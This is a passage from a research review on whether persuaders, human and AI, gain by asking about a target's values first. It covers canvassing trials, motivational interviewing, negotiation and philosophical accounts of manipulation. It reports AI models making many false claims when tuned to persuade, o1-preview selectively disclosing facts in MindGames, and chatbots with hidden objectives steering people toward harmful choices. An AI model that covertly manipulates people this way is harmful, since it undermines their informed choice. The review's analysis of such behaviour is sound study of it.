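So far, this report has treated a target's values as facts for the persuader to discover. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that talking with a chatbot can change the values people report, even when the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. In the experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice for people who had asked for help with real dilemmas. Before writing their advice on one dilemma, most participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. A control group instead read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced.

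Participants filled in a standard values questionnaire after each dilemma. Those who had talked with a model moved towards personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than the control group. These small to medium effects (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) came mainly from values about personal advancement. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had nearly disappeared.

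An answer about values may therefore depend on when the persuader asks for it. If Marta talks with Tom about his career for ten minutes and then asks what matters most to him, he may give his own ambitions more weight than he would have before they talked. He would be answering truthfully, but she might plan her whole case around a priority that will fade by the evening. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which merely asking people to reflect on their values changed what they reported.

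This also makes the last of the five tests harder to apply. Whether Tom would endorse a change if he were fully informed depends on which of his priorities he uses to judge it. A persuader could shift someone's priorities and get a decision before those priorities shift back. The experiment doesn't show that anyone can do this, since the participants were advising strangers and the shift didn't make their advice noticeably more alike. But it gives researchers a reason to ask about values more than once, including some time after the conversation.

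### Why a small average gain doesn't make asking useless

In Marta's first decision about what to tell Tom, she could offer either recipes or a talk about the climate, and learning his obstacle raised her chance of success by 0.12, from 0.34 to 0.46. If she can instead send him a long message containing both, and each works as well as it would alone, she succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46 without knowing anything about him. Learning his obstacle then adds nothing. The recipes still matter only if Tom is short of time, but she no longer has to choose between them and the talk. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation is in roughly the same position.

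A thin profile can also be worthless because it wouldn't change the persuader's choice. If Marta has to choose after all, she should offer the recipes whenever the probability that time is Tom's obstacle exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose she could learn from a demographic form only whether this probability is 0.7 or 0.5, each equally likely. She would offer the recipes in both cases, so the form would be worth zero, although the full answer is still worth 0.12. Asking Tom might get her that answer. A null result for demographic tailoring is therefore only weak evidence about elicitation.

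The gain of 0.43 points needs another explanation, since those models had the target's written reasons. One possibility is that the models without them could learn much the same things from the conversation. If Tom mentions his twenty-minute dinners in his first reply, a persuader who already knew about them has an advantage for only one message. The comparison then measures the value of knowing early and doesn't show how badly a persuader would do without ever finding out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points with a single 200-word message and by 2.94 points more in conversation. Some of that difference may come from responding to what people said, and some from having room for more facts.

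An average can also hide large gains for a few people. A gain of 4.3 points for one person in ten and none for the rest would average 0.43. Hackenburg and colleagues instead take the small gain as support for theories that people respond to the same political message in similar ways. That is a reasonable reading of their data, and it means that an AI persuader with plenty of facts probably has little to gain by asking about politics. This is less likely to hold for a decision like Tom's, which depends on private facts about his kitchen and his children that no general argument would contain.

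### What the experiments measured

These studies define success differently, which may explain some of their disagreements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies comparing language models with human persuaders and found almost no average difference. The studies varied a great deal, and their outcomes included attitude change, support for a policy, intentions, compliance and ratings of how effective a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate real persuasion. Only one of their twelve estimates involved personalisation, so the pooled result provides almost no evidence about tailoring.

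| Outcome | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement just after the conversation | Salvi and colleagues | Whether the change lasts or affects behaviour |
| Agreement a month later | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Whether the person would still agree with all the facts |
| A real donation | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Whether the donor would approve of how the persuader got it |
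| A choice between two ads | Meguellati and colleagues | Whether either ad would sell anything |
| A rating of persuasiveness | Wei and colleagues | Whether the person's opinion moved |

Most of these outcomes bear on the fourth test, which is whether the target changed because of what the persuader said. The attitude experiments pass it well because they used random assignment and a control group. Participants in the first of the 2025 experiments still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift a month after talking with GPT-4o. Donations are stronger evidence than ratings because they cost the target money. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

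Ratings of persuasiveness are the weakest evidence. In the headset study, the chatbot's advantage in these ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 after participants learned about the sensing, while its effect on their opinions did not clearly change. The study had only 24 participants and a fixed order of conversations, so this proves little, but a target could plausibly think less of a persuader and still be persuaded.

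The outcomes are less informative about the earlier tests. But researchers can check whether a persuader uses what it knows by giving it false information about the target, as Hackenburg and Margetts did, and seeing whether it becomes less persuasive. Salvi and colleagues compared the texts and found that GPT-4's style was much the same with and without a profile, at least on the features they measured. If the profiles helped, they must have done so through the arguments' content.

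None of these outcomes shows whether the target would endorse the change if fully informed, and there is some reason to doubt it. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the combinations of model, instructions and training that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would persuade most, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is nearly seven false or misleading claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. They found no sign that inaccuracy itself persuaded people, since models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was held constant. Still, someone who has heard that many false or misleading claims is poorly placed to judge their own change of mind. To test whether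 participants would still endorse the change, researchers could correct the claims afterwards and ask for their opinions again.

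## Field and clinical studies of persuaders who ask first

Language models became less persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told them to imitate deep canvassing, but human campaigners have had some success with the method. Campaigners use it in unsolicited conversations with voters who hold firm views on subjects such as immigration.

### How deep canvassing works

A deep canvasser knocks on a stranger's door and tries to have a conversation of about ten minutes. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe a version in which the canvasser wants the voter to support policies that help immigrants without legal status:

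1. She asks what the voter thinks of a policy and what considerations they see on each side.
2. She asks about the voter's own experience, including a time when someone showed them compassion when they really needed it.
3. She tells stories of her own, about an immigrant she knows or about herself if she is one.
4. She asks what the voter makes of these stories, hoping they will say something aloud that conflicts with the view they started with.
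5. She corrects common misconceptions, gives her own reasons, and asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind and why.

Throughout, she shows curiosity about the voter's views and doesn't criticise them, even if the voter says something hostile about immigrants.

Kalla and Broockman think people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Voters who change their minds have to admit they were wrong, and they may feel manipulated. Arguments make this worse because they are obvious attempts to persuade and are easy to answer. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs. Stories are harder to argue with, and conceding a point is easier when the listener hasn't passed judgment. In this account, the canvasser's questions help by building trust and leading voters to persuade themselves, and what the canvasser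 learns from the answers has no particular role.

### The first sound trial

*Science* published an apparently impressive study of canvassing by LaCour and Green in 2014 and retracted it in May 2015. LaCour denied the accusations but said the original data no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran their own trial in Miami with the organisation whose canvassing LaCour and Green claimed to have studied.

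Broockman and Kalla first recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. Of these, 501 later came to the door when one of 56 canvassers knocked. Some talked with the canvasser about transgender people and the others about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to explain their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when someone had judged them negatively for being different. They then encouraged voters to see a parallel between that experience and what transgender people go through.

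The conversations raised voters' warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a survey tool called a feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. On a broader index of acceptance, voters who had these conversations still differed from the comparison group in all four follow-up surveys, the last of them three months after the visit.

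In the first two surveys, the groups equally supported a law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender". When they defined it in the later surveys, a gap of 0.36 points appeared on a scale from −3 to +3. They had registered this explanation before the six-week survey, but they came up with it after two null results, so the evidence on the law is weaker than the evidence on acceptance.

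They also showed everyone an attack advertisement from a campaign against a similar law. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained between them. This has some bearing on the fifth test of success, because a view that survives the other side's case is more likely to be one the person would hold if fully informed. But the evidence is weak, because the advertisements relied on stereotypes and voters would have learned little that was true from them.

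### What the stories added

The Miami conversations combined so many techniques that the trial couldn't show which of them mattered. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman therefore tested the immigration conversation against a shortened version without the exchange of stories, and against a one-minute conversation on another topic. Canvassers reached 2,374 voters in Tennessee and California. Two further experiments again measured attitudes towards transgender people. In one, some voters only saw other people's stories in a video, and in the other, canvassers spoke to voters by telephone.

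The table gives the effects in standard deviations, averaged over all the follow-up surveys. The first column of effects covers everyone who identified themselves to the canvasser, including people who then ended the conversation. The second shows the estimated effect on those who stayed long enough to give their view of the policy.

| Conversation | Whose stories | Effect on everyone reached | Effect on those who gave their view |
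|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, 2016 | Voter, canvasser, video | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigration, full | Voter, canvasser | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigration, shortened | None | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, at the door | Voter, canvasser, video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, at the door | Video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, by telephone | Voter, canvasser | 0.04 | 0.08 |

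An effect of 0.08 is small but noticeable in politics. In the immigration experiment, voters strongly supported 29 per cent of the proposed policies after the unrelated conversation and 33 per cent after the full one. The effect on policy views was 0.11 after a week and 0.08 in the last survey, which the average voter took about four and a half months after the visit. The effect on prejudice was smaller and had become statistically uncertain by then.

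In the shortened version, the canvassers still asked voters for their opinions and reasons, listened, corrected misconceptions and made their case. This had no detectable effect. Marta would be doing much the same if she asked Tom what he thought of vegetarianism and then gave her usual speech. The canvassers worked from standard talking points, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had chosen arguments to suit each voter's answer.

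The full conversation also averaged 11 minutes, compared with 5 for the shortened one, so length may explain part of the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt this because longer conversations did no better in their second experiment.

That experiment also casts doubt on the idea that voters have to recall their own experiences to be persuaded, because the video worked as well alone as it did with the voter's and canvasser's stories. Voters might still have persuaded themselves while discussing the video, but the canvasser did not need to ask for their stories first.

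In a later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) distinguish three uses of stories and find support for the one they call "perspective-getting", in which voters hear about the experiences of people in the other group. The name is confusing here because it doesn't refer to canvassers learning the voters' perspective. If perspective-getting is what makes deep canvassing work, the most useful part of the conversation may be something the canvasser tells the voter.

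### Does good listening help?

In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of listening and storytelling separately. Professional canvassers had roughly ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser would practise high-quality, non-judgmental listening. Participants therefore got both, one or neither.

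The story reduced prejudice and changed participants' views on policy, and these changes lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but the story persuaded people just as well without it. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, concludes in BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) that listening has clear value between people but may do less to change minds than many had assumed.

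This is direct evidence against the idea that listening well makes a persuader more convincing by earning people's trust. Participants did trust the persuaders who listened well more, but they weren't more convinced by them. The listening was evidently good enough for participants to notice, so a weak treatment can't explain the result.

The trial makes a large benefit from listening unlikely, but it could still have missed a small one. Testing whether listening strengthens a story requires comparing the story's effect in two halves of the sample. With 1,485 people in four equal groups, the margin of error on that comparison is about plus or minus 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for each participant's earlier answers might halve the margin, but it would still be as large as the entire effect of many of the doorstep conversations.

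Trust may also matter more for some messages than others. Tom doesn't need to trust Marta much to be moved by a story about a neighbour who gave up meat. But if she tells him that beans contain enough protein for his children, he has to take her word for it or look it up.

Other experiments have found that listening does change the speaker's attitudes. *Listening to understand* reports four experiments on disagreements, in which speakers came to hold less extreme views when their listeners gave them high-quality attention. They also felt more connected to the listener and reflected on their attitudes less defensively. Moin, Itzchakov and colleagues (2025), in *Deep listening training to bridge divides*, also attribute attitude change to intimacy and self-insight.

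These findings are compatible with the canvassing trial, because a less extreme view isn't necessarily closer to the one a persuader wants. If Marta listens well while Tom defends steak, he may notice that he is less sure than he sounded and still have no interest in lentils. Some researchers compare good listening with bad listening that they create by distracting the listener, for instance with flickering screens behind the speaker. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* points out that this may simply make the listener seem rude, in which case the experiment would measure the harm done by rudeness as well as the benefit of listening.

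### Asking someone compared with imagining their view

None of these trials measured how much the persuader learned. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) measured this, but without any persuasion. Its 24 experiments tested whether people understand others better when they try to imagine the other person's point of view. About two thirds of the people surveyed expected this to help. It didn't help, and on the whole it made participants slightly less accurate.

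The 25th experiment added the option of asking. In 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. A control group used whatever strategy they liked.

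| What the predictor did first | Average error in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 |

Unsurprisingly, people who had just heard the answers did better. But they were no more confident than those who had only imagined, and people in every group greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right. Someone who has never asked may therefore see no need to, just as Marta, after forty years as Tom's sister, probably feels she knows why he eats meat.

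The gains were also narrow. People who had asked about half the statements improved on those but did no better than the control group on the rest. The statements were deliberately unrelated, and real opinions are often more connected. Still, persuaders shouldn't expect questions about one topic to reveal much about another.

This is good evidence that asking questions can provide information that even people who know each other well don't have. But the researchers supplied the questions, and the partners had no reason to mislead each other. In MindGames, o1-preview often failed to choose what to ask, and a strategic target makes it difficult to get a candid answer.

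People who asked about every statement also gave opinions that were closer to their partner's than people in the control group did. Eyal and colleagues suggest that the askers may have moved towards what they heard. A persuader might not want this effect. Marta could start by asking Tom why he loves barbecues and end up liking them more herself.

### When the answers don't matter

A persuader who asks more questions doesn't always learn more. Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) paired 398 people for 15-minute online chats and secretly told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Partners liked the frequent askers more, rating them 5.79 out of 7 compared with 5.31 for those who asked few questions. But the frequent askers were not significantly better at predicting which activities their partners enjoyed. Huang and colleagues suggest that having to think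 up extra questions may have made it harder to remember the answers. Among people given no instructions, those who asked more did learn more, but this may be because they were more interested in their partners.

So the questions made people like the asker more but largely didn't improve what the asker knew. The askers didn't expect to be better liked. An independent audit later found several minor reporting errors in the paper but confirmed its conclusions, according to *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025).

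The benefit may not extend to every setting. Huang and colleagues also studied speed dating and reported that people who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates. *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* (2019) reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and found that men who asked more questions tended to get fewer. Huang and colleagues dispute the reanalysis. Either way, people who like someone in a friendly chat won't necessarily do what that person wants. The canvassing trial shows that a persuader can become better liked without gaining any more compliance.

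Some questions seem to affect what people do even when nobody uses the answers. In *The Influence of Verbal Responses to Common Greetings on Compliance Behavior*, Howard (1990) found that people were more likely to agree to a charity's request if the caller first asked how they were feeling and waited for a reply. The caller learned nothing from the answer about whether or how to make the request. Howard's explanation is that people find it awkward to seem ungenerous just after saying they feel fine.

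Other studies ask people about the behaviour itself. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) asked some students whether they would vote in the 1984 American presidential election. Of those asked, 87 per cent voted, compared with 62 per cent of those not asked. The study was small, and Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) found no such effect when they repeated it in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout*. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016) pooled 116 published tests of this kind in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and estimated a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which may be too high if researchers tended not to publish null results. The effect was larger for behaviour that is easy and socially approved.

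These studies separate the effect of asking a question from the effect of the information that comes with it better than canvassing studies do. They also suggest a limit to the effect of asking. Asking Tom whether he expects to eat less meat this month may nudge him to do so if he already thinks he should, but if he sees nothing wrong with eating meat, he has no reason to say yes and then live up to it.

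### Motivational interviewing

The questions in motivational interviewing are meant to lead clients to persuade themselves. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this style of counselling for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit such as drinking or smoking. The counsellor asks open questions, which the client can't answer with yes or no, and offers reflections, which restate what the client has said or seems to mean. Both are meant to get the client to voice their own reasons for changing. Practitioners call these reasons change talk, and they call reasons for staying the same sustain talk.

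A counsellor may ask a smoker how important quitting is to them, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the smoker says 4, the counsellor asks why they didn't choose a lower number. The smoker can only answer by giving reasons for quitting, perhaps that their daughter has started to complain about the smell. The counsellor might reflect back that the daughter's opinion matters to the smoker, and ask what else would be better if they quit. If the counsellor had asked why the number wasn't higher, the smoker would have given reasons for smoking.

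Motivational interviewing works moderately well. Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues (2010) combined 119 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing*. The method improved outcomes by an average of 0.28 standard deviations compared with weak alternatives, such as a waiting list or a leaflet. It did about as well as other specific treatments (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, not statistically significant), many of which rely more on advice and instruction.

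The evidence that change talk is what helps is less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) covers 36 studies. When counsellors kept more closely to the method, change talk made up a slightly larger share of what clients said about changing (a correlation of 0.11). Clients with a larger share of change talk later did somewhat less of the risky behaviour (0.16). If both correlations were causal, the effect of the counsellor's technique on behaviour through change talk would be only about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.16). They may not be causal, because clients who are about to quit anyway probably have more to say in favour of quitting.

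The amount of change talk on its own didn't predict how clients did, but clients who voiced more sustain talk did worse (a correlation of 0.19). Counsellors who used more of the recommended techniques heard more of both. It may matter more to avoid prompting clients to repeat their reasons for staying the same than to draw out their reasons for change. For example, Marta could do more harm by asking Tom why he likes steak than good by asking him about factory farming.

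Chatbots can now hold conversations of this kind. Mahmood, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers Towards the Decision to Quit*, tested one on 106 smokers. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the chatbot, or from its questions in particular.

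In *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, He, Basar and colleagues (2024) assigned 229 smokers to either a chatbot that used motivational interviewing or one that confronted them about their smoking. Smokers rated the first chatbot better overall, mostly because they preferred the experience of talking to it. Their intention to quit and their confidence that they could rose in both groups, and the chatbot's style made less difference to these. As with listening in the canvassing trial, the gentler approach improved people's opinion of the persuader more than it advanced the persuader's goal.

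### Clients and adversaries

Smokers who talk to a counsellor usually want help, at least in part. They have reasons for quitting that the counsellor can bring out by asking, and they have little to gain by hiding them. People whose interests conflict with the persuader's lack such reasons to change, and they have more to gain by hiding what they think.

Research on negotiation shows how much it matters to ask what people value. Suppose Marta and Tom are planning a family party and must agree on the date and the menu. Getting his way is worth 10 points to Tom on the date and 4 on the menu. For Marta, the values are reversed. If they compromise halfway on both, each gets 7 points. If they learn that their priorities differ, Tom can choose the date and Marta the menu, and each gets 10.

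Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, tested whether asking helps people find such trades. In one experiment, both negotiators asked about the other's interests or both revealed their own. In a second, only one negotiator did so, and joint outcomes still improved. Negotiators who revealed their interests did not end up worse off than their opponents, and those who judged the other side's interests more accurately reached better agreements. In this setting, asking helped by gathering information, and the person who answers can benefit too.

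This depends on there being a trade to find. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) reports two later experiments in which revealing their preferences hurt negotiators' results. Experienced negotiators did much better than inexperienced ones, especially when the stakes were high and one side could gain only at the other's expense. If Marta learns how much the date matters to Tom and he knows nothing about her priorities, she can pretend it matters just as much to her and give it up only in return for the menu and his promise to do the washing-up.

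People seem to adjust what they reveal accordingly. In *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997), pairs with cooperative motives reached agreement by exchanging information, while self-interested pairs shared little. Pairs that exchanged more information understood each other's side better, but only among the cooperative pairs. This is roughly what the models of strategic targets predict.

Self-persuasion may not work in sales either. A counsellor can draw out a smoker's reasons for quitting because the smoker has some. If a salesman asks Tom why he would like an extended warranty on his freezer, Tom may have no reason to give, and the question may only remind him that he is talking to a salesman. Canvassing falls somewhere between counselling and sales. The voters didn't ask for the visit and many disagreed with the canvasser, but they had nothing to lose by answering honestly.

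This all assumes that the target knows which kind of conversation they are in. Tom would guard his answers with the freezer salesman, but he might talk freely to his sister about his money worries, even if she was earning a commission on the warranty. A persuader who can pass for a counsellor or a friend may get someone to speak as candidly as a consenting client would, without that person's consent.

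## When asking first makes persuasion manipulative

A counsellor and a salesman might both ask Tom what worries him about a decision and get the same answer. The counsellor could use it to address the worry, while the salesman could use it to keep the worry from coming up. Many people would say only the salesman manipulates Tom. Philosophers disagree about why, and on some accounts the counsellor can be manipulative too.

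The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers treat manipulation as wrong by definition. For example, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location may be doing the right thing.

### The case for asking and the case against it

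*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering people reasons they can think about and evaluate. What counts as a reason for Tom depends on what he values, so Marta may have to ask what he cares about before she can reason with him. Asking also lets her answer the doubts he has rather than those she would expect from a man of his age.

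Tom can also correct her. She may learn that his doctor wants him to get more iron, and decide that he should keep eating meat for now. In the study of couples by Eyal and colleagues, people who asked about every statement ended up with opinions closer to their partner's. One would hope for this when two people reason together, even though it is inconvenient for a persuader.

But Tom's answers also show Marta where he is weak. Susser and colleagues warn that someone who knows a person's preferences, habits and finances can work out how they are vulnerable and when they are most open to influence. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or stressed. Facebook said it had never targeted advertisements this way. Facebook would have had to infer these feelings from posts and pictures, whereas a chatbot can ask people about them directly.

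A persuader can also get answers under a false purpose, as Marta would if she hid her commission on Tom's warranty.

Finally, asking makes it easier to mislead someone by leaving things out. Suppose a freezer has five drawbacks, and only one would put Tom off. A salesman can leave out one drawback without arousing suspicion. If he picks at random, he hides the one that matters to Tom a fifth of the time. If he first asks Tom what matters to him, he can hide it every time without saying anything false.

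### Three persuaders

The accounts of manipulation are easier to compare on particular cases.

In the first, the smoker from the earlier example has come to his counsellor for help, and she asks why he rated the importance of quitting at 4 and not lower.

In the second, a salesman asks Tom what he needs in a freezer. Tom says he worries about electricity bills and that the freezer will stand outside his children's bedroom. The salesman truthfully tells him the freezer is cheap to run and has a ten-year guarantee, but doesn't mention that the motor rattles.

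The third case is a win in the example game of MindGames described earlier. The player asks what the target knows and likes, then discloses two true facts that move it from C to A, though it would have chosen B if it had known all the facts. Moore and colleagues told participants only at the end of the experiment that they had not been talking to other people. Some players may have believed they were keeping facts from a person, so it makes sense to judge the case as if the target were one.

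### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

The counsellor's aim is obvious to the smoker. He may not notice that her question can only bring out reasons for quitting, but she would explain this if he asked. She also draws on reasons he already has and doesn't exploit a weakness, so on this account she doesn't manipulate him.

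The salesman is harder to classify. Tom knows the salesman wants to make a sale, but not that he used the remark about the bedroom to decide what to leave out. Tom could discover the rattle by asking about noise, though nothing in the conversation prompts him to. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether we judge the sales pitch, which is open, or the omission, which is hidden. The omission makes the difference to Tom's choice, so the salesman is probably manipulating him.

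The MindGames player does too, if the target is a person who accepts what the player says as readily as the program does and never wonders what the player has left out.

### Influence that leads the target astray

In 1996, Robert Noggle argued for a different account, in which there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if someone dwells on a less relevant matter and neglects a more relevant one.

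Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account "influencer-centered" because whether an act is manipulative depends on what the influencer is trying to do. The counsellor thinks that the smoker's reasons for quitting are good and that he pays them too little attention. She is trying to bring him closer to the ideals, so she doesn't manipulate him. The salesman manipulates Tom if he realises that noise matters and steers Tom's attention towards the electricity bill, but not if he sincerely thinks nobody could hear the rattle through a wall.

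In the MindGames case, everything the player says is true, and the target ends up knowing more than it did before. But on Noggle's account the player is still manipulating the target, because the player wants the target to conclude that A is its best option and knows this is false.

Suppose another player discloses the same two facts without asking any questions, and wins by luck. This player doesn't know what the target likes, and may honestly think that A suits it. On Noggle's account, the lucky player doesn't manipulate the target, although the words and the result are the same. Asking gives the first player the knowledge that makes the disclosures manipulative.

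Some philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the target's state of mind is faulty, regardless of what the influencer thinks of it. By that test, both players manipulate the target. But a doctor who gave her best advice and turned out to be wrong would also be manipulating her patient, unless the definition required some fault on her part.

Either win may be manipulative even though the target reasons perfectly from what it knows. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception and lack of transparency as always circumventing a person's rational decision-making. MindGames is a counterexample if withholding facts counts as a lack of transparency, because the player relies on the target's reasoning rather than circumventing it. Massimo Renzo's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, fits the game better. He argues that manipulators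 exploit people's ability to act on reasons, using it to stop them from responding properly to the reasons they have.

### Indifference to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness. He later changed the word to indifference because, he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan meticulously.

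On this account, the counsellor manipulates the smoker if she would happily have used any trick that made him quit, but not if she chose her question because it helps him see his own reasons. Klenk applies the same reasoning to parents who get a child to do something by whatever means work. He doesn't think this settles whether the parents act wrongly, and he suspects manipulating young children is often permissible.

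The salesman tells Tom about real advantages of the freezer, so his method reveals reasons to buy it. But if he chose those advantages only because mentioning them sells freezers, and would just as readily have said that Tom's neighbours would envy him, he is indifferent in Klenk's sense. Similarly, the MindGames player can move the program only by giving it facts, but a player who would have used flattery if it had worked is still a manipulator. This applies to the lucky player too.

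Taken literally, however, Klenk's definition covers only reasons for doing what the influencer wants, so it can miss selective disclosure. Suppose another salesman would sell a freezer only by giving good reasons to buy it, but always leaves out the reasons not to. Under this definition he isn't a manipulator, because he cares about revealing the reasons it covers, yet he has misled Tom as badly as the first salesman did.

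### Criteria for AI systems

Noggle's account is difficult to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what the influencer intends. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts of this kind work well when people use AI to trick others, but are hard to apply when the system itself may be the manipulator, since AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses four criteria for manipulation that don't require the system to have a mind: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

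A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding these incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For a sales chatbot, arrows run from its message to Tom's belief about the freezer, from his belief to his purchase, and from the purchase to the reward. Since this path passes through Tom's belief, the chatbot has an incentive to change that belief, and the incentive is the same whether the new belief is true or false.

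A system may have an incentive and not act on it. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how to affect some objective. One sign of intent is that the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected people differently. By this standard, o1-preview showed more signs of intent in MindGames' revealed condition, where it usually chose facts to suit the target's values, than in the hidden condition, where it often disclosed facts without finding out those values.

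Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is harder to define because it depends on a comparison. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In the example game, C is worth 0, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 to a target that knows all the facts. The target would have chosen C if the player had said nothing, but it chose A, so the player left it better off. With full information it would have chosen B, so the player did harm it if the comparison is with telling it everything.

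Carroll and colleagues don't combine the criteria into a single definition, because each has problems. For example, people disagree about which influences are harmful, and there is no accepted way to measure intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. This suggests why incentives and objectives still deserve attention.

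| Account | Counsellor | Salesman | MindGames player who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits weaknesses | Not manipulative | Probably manipulative | Manipulative if the target is trusting |
| Influence meant to make someone fall short of ideals | Not manipulative if she thinks his reasons are good | Manipulative if he thinks the noise matters | Manipulative, though a lucky player who never asks may not be |
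| Indifference to revealing reasons | Manipulative if she would have used any trick | Manipulative if he would have used any trick | Manipulative if the player would have used any trick |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Intent, but little covertness and no harm | All four, if the noise turns out to matter | Incentive, intent and covertness, with harm depending on the comparison |

The accounts differ most over the counsellor and the lucky player. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, would not expect the accounts to agree, because he thinks that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases resemble clear examples of it to varying degrees. The features that count include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and not being transparent. All three persuaders get into the target's head by asking questions, but the salesman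 and the player are less transparent than the counsellor about what they do with the answers.

### Disclosing the purpose and getting consent

People can manipulate each other openly. A rule that let persuaders ask whatever they like if they say what they are trying to achieve would stop Marta from hiding her commission, but it would still allow open manipulation. In one of Klenk's examples, which comes from Anne Barnhill, Janice's father doesn't want her to visit New York. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams keeps offering her drinks and praising drunkenness, without hiding why. She relapses and loses the promotion.

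Susser and colleagues reply that openly playing on someone's feelings is usually a failed attempt to do it covertly. Once people know someone is trying to influence them, they can allow for it. Klenk objects that a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride behaves no better if the buyer sees through it. He adds that if manipulation depends on the victim not noticing it, governments may try to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

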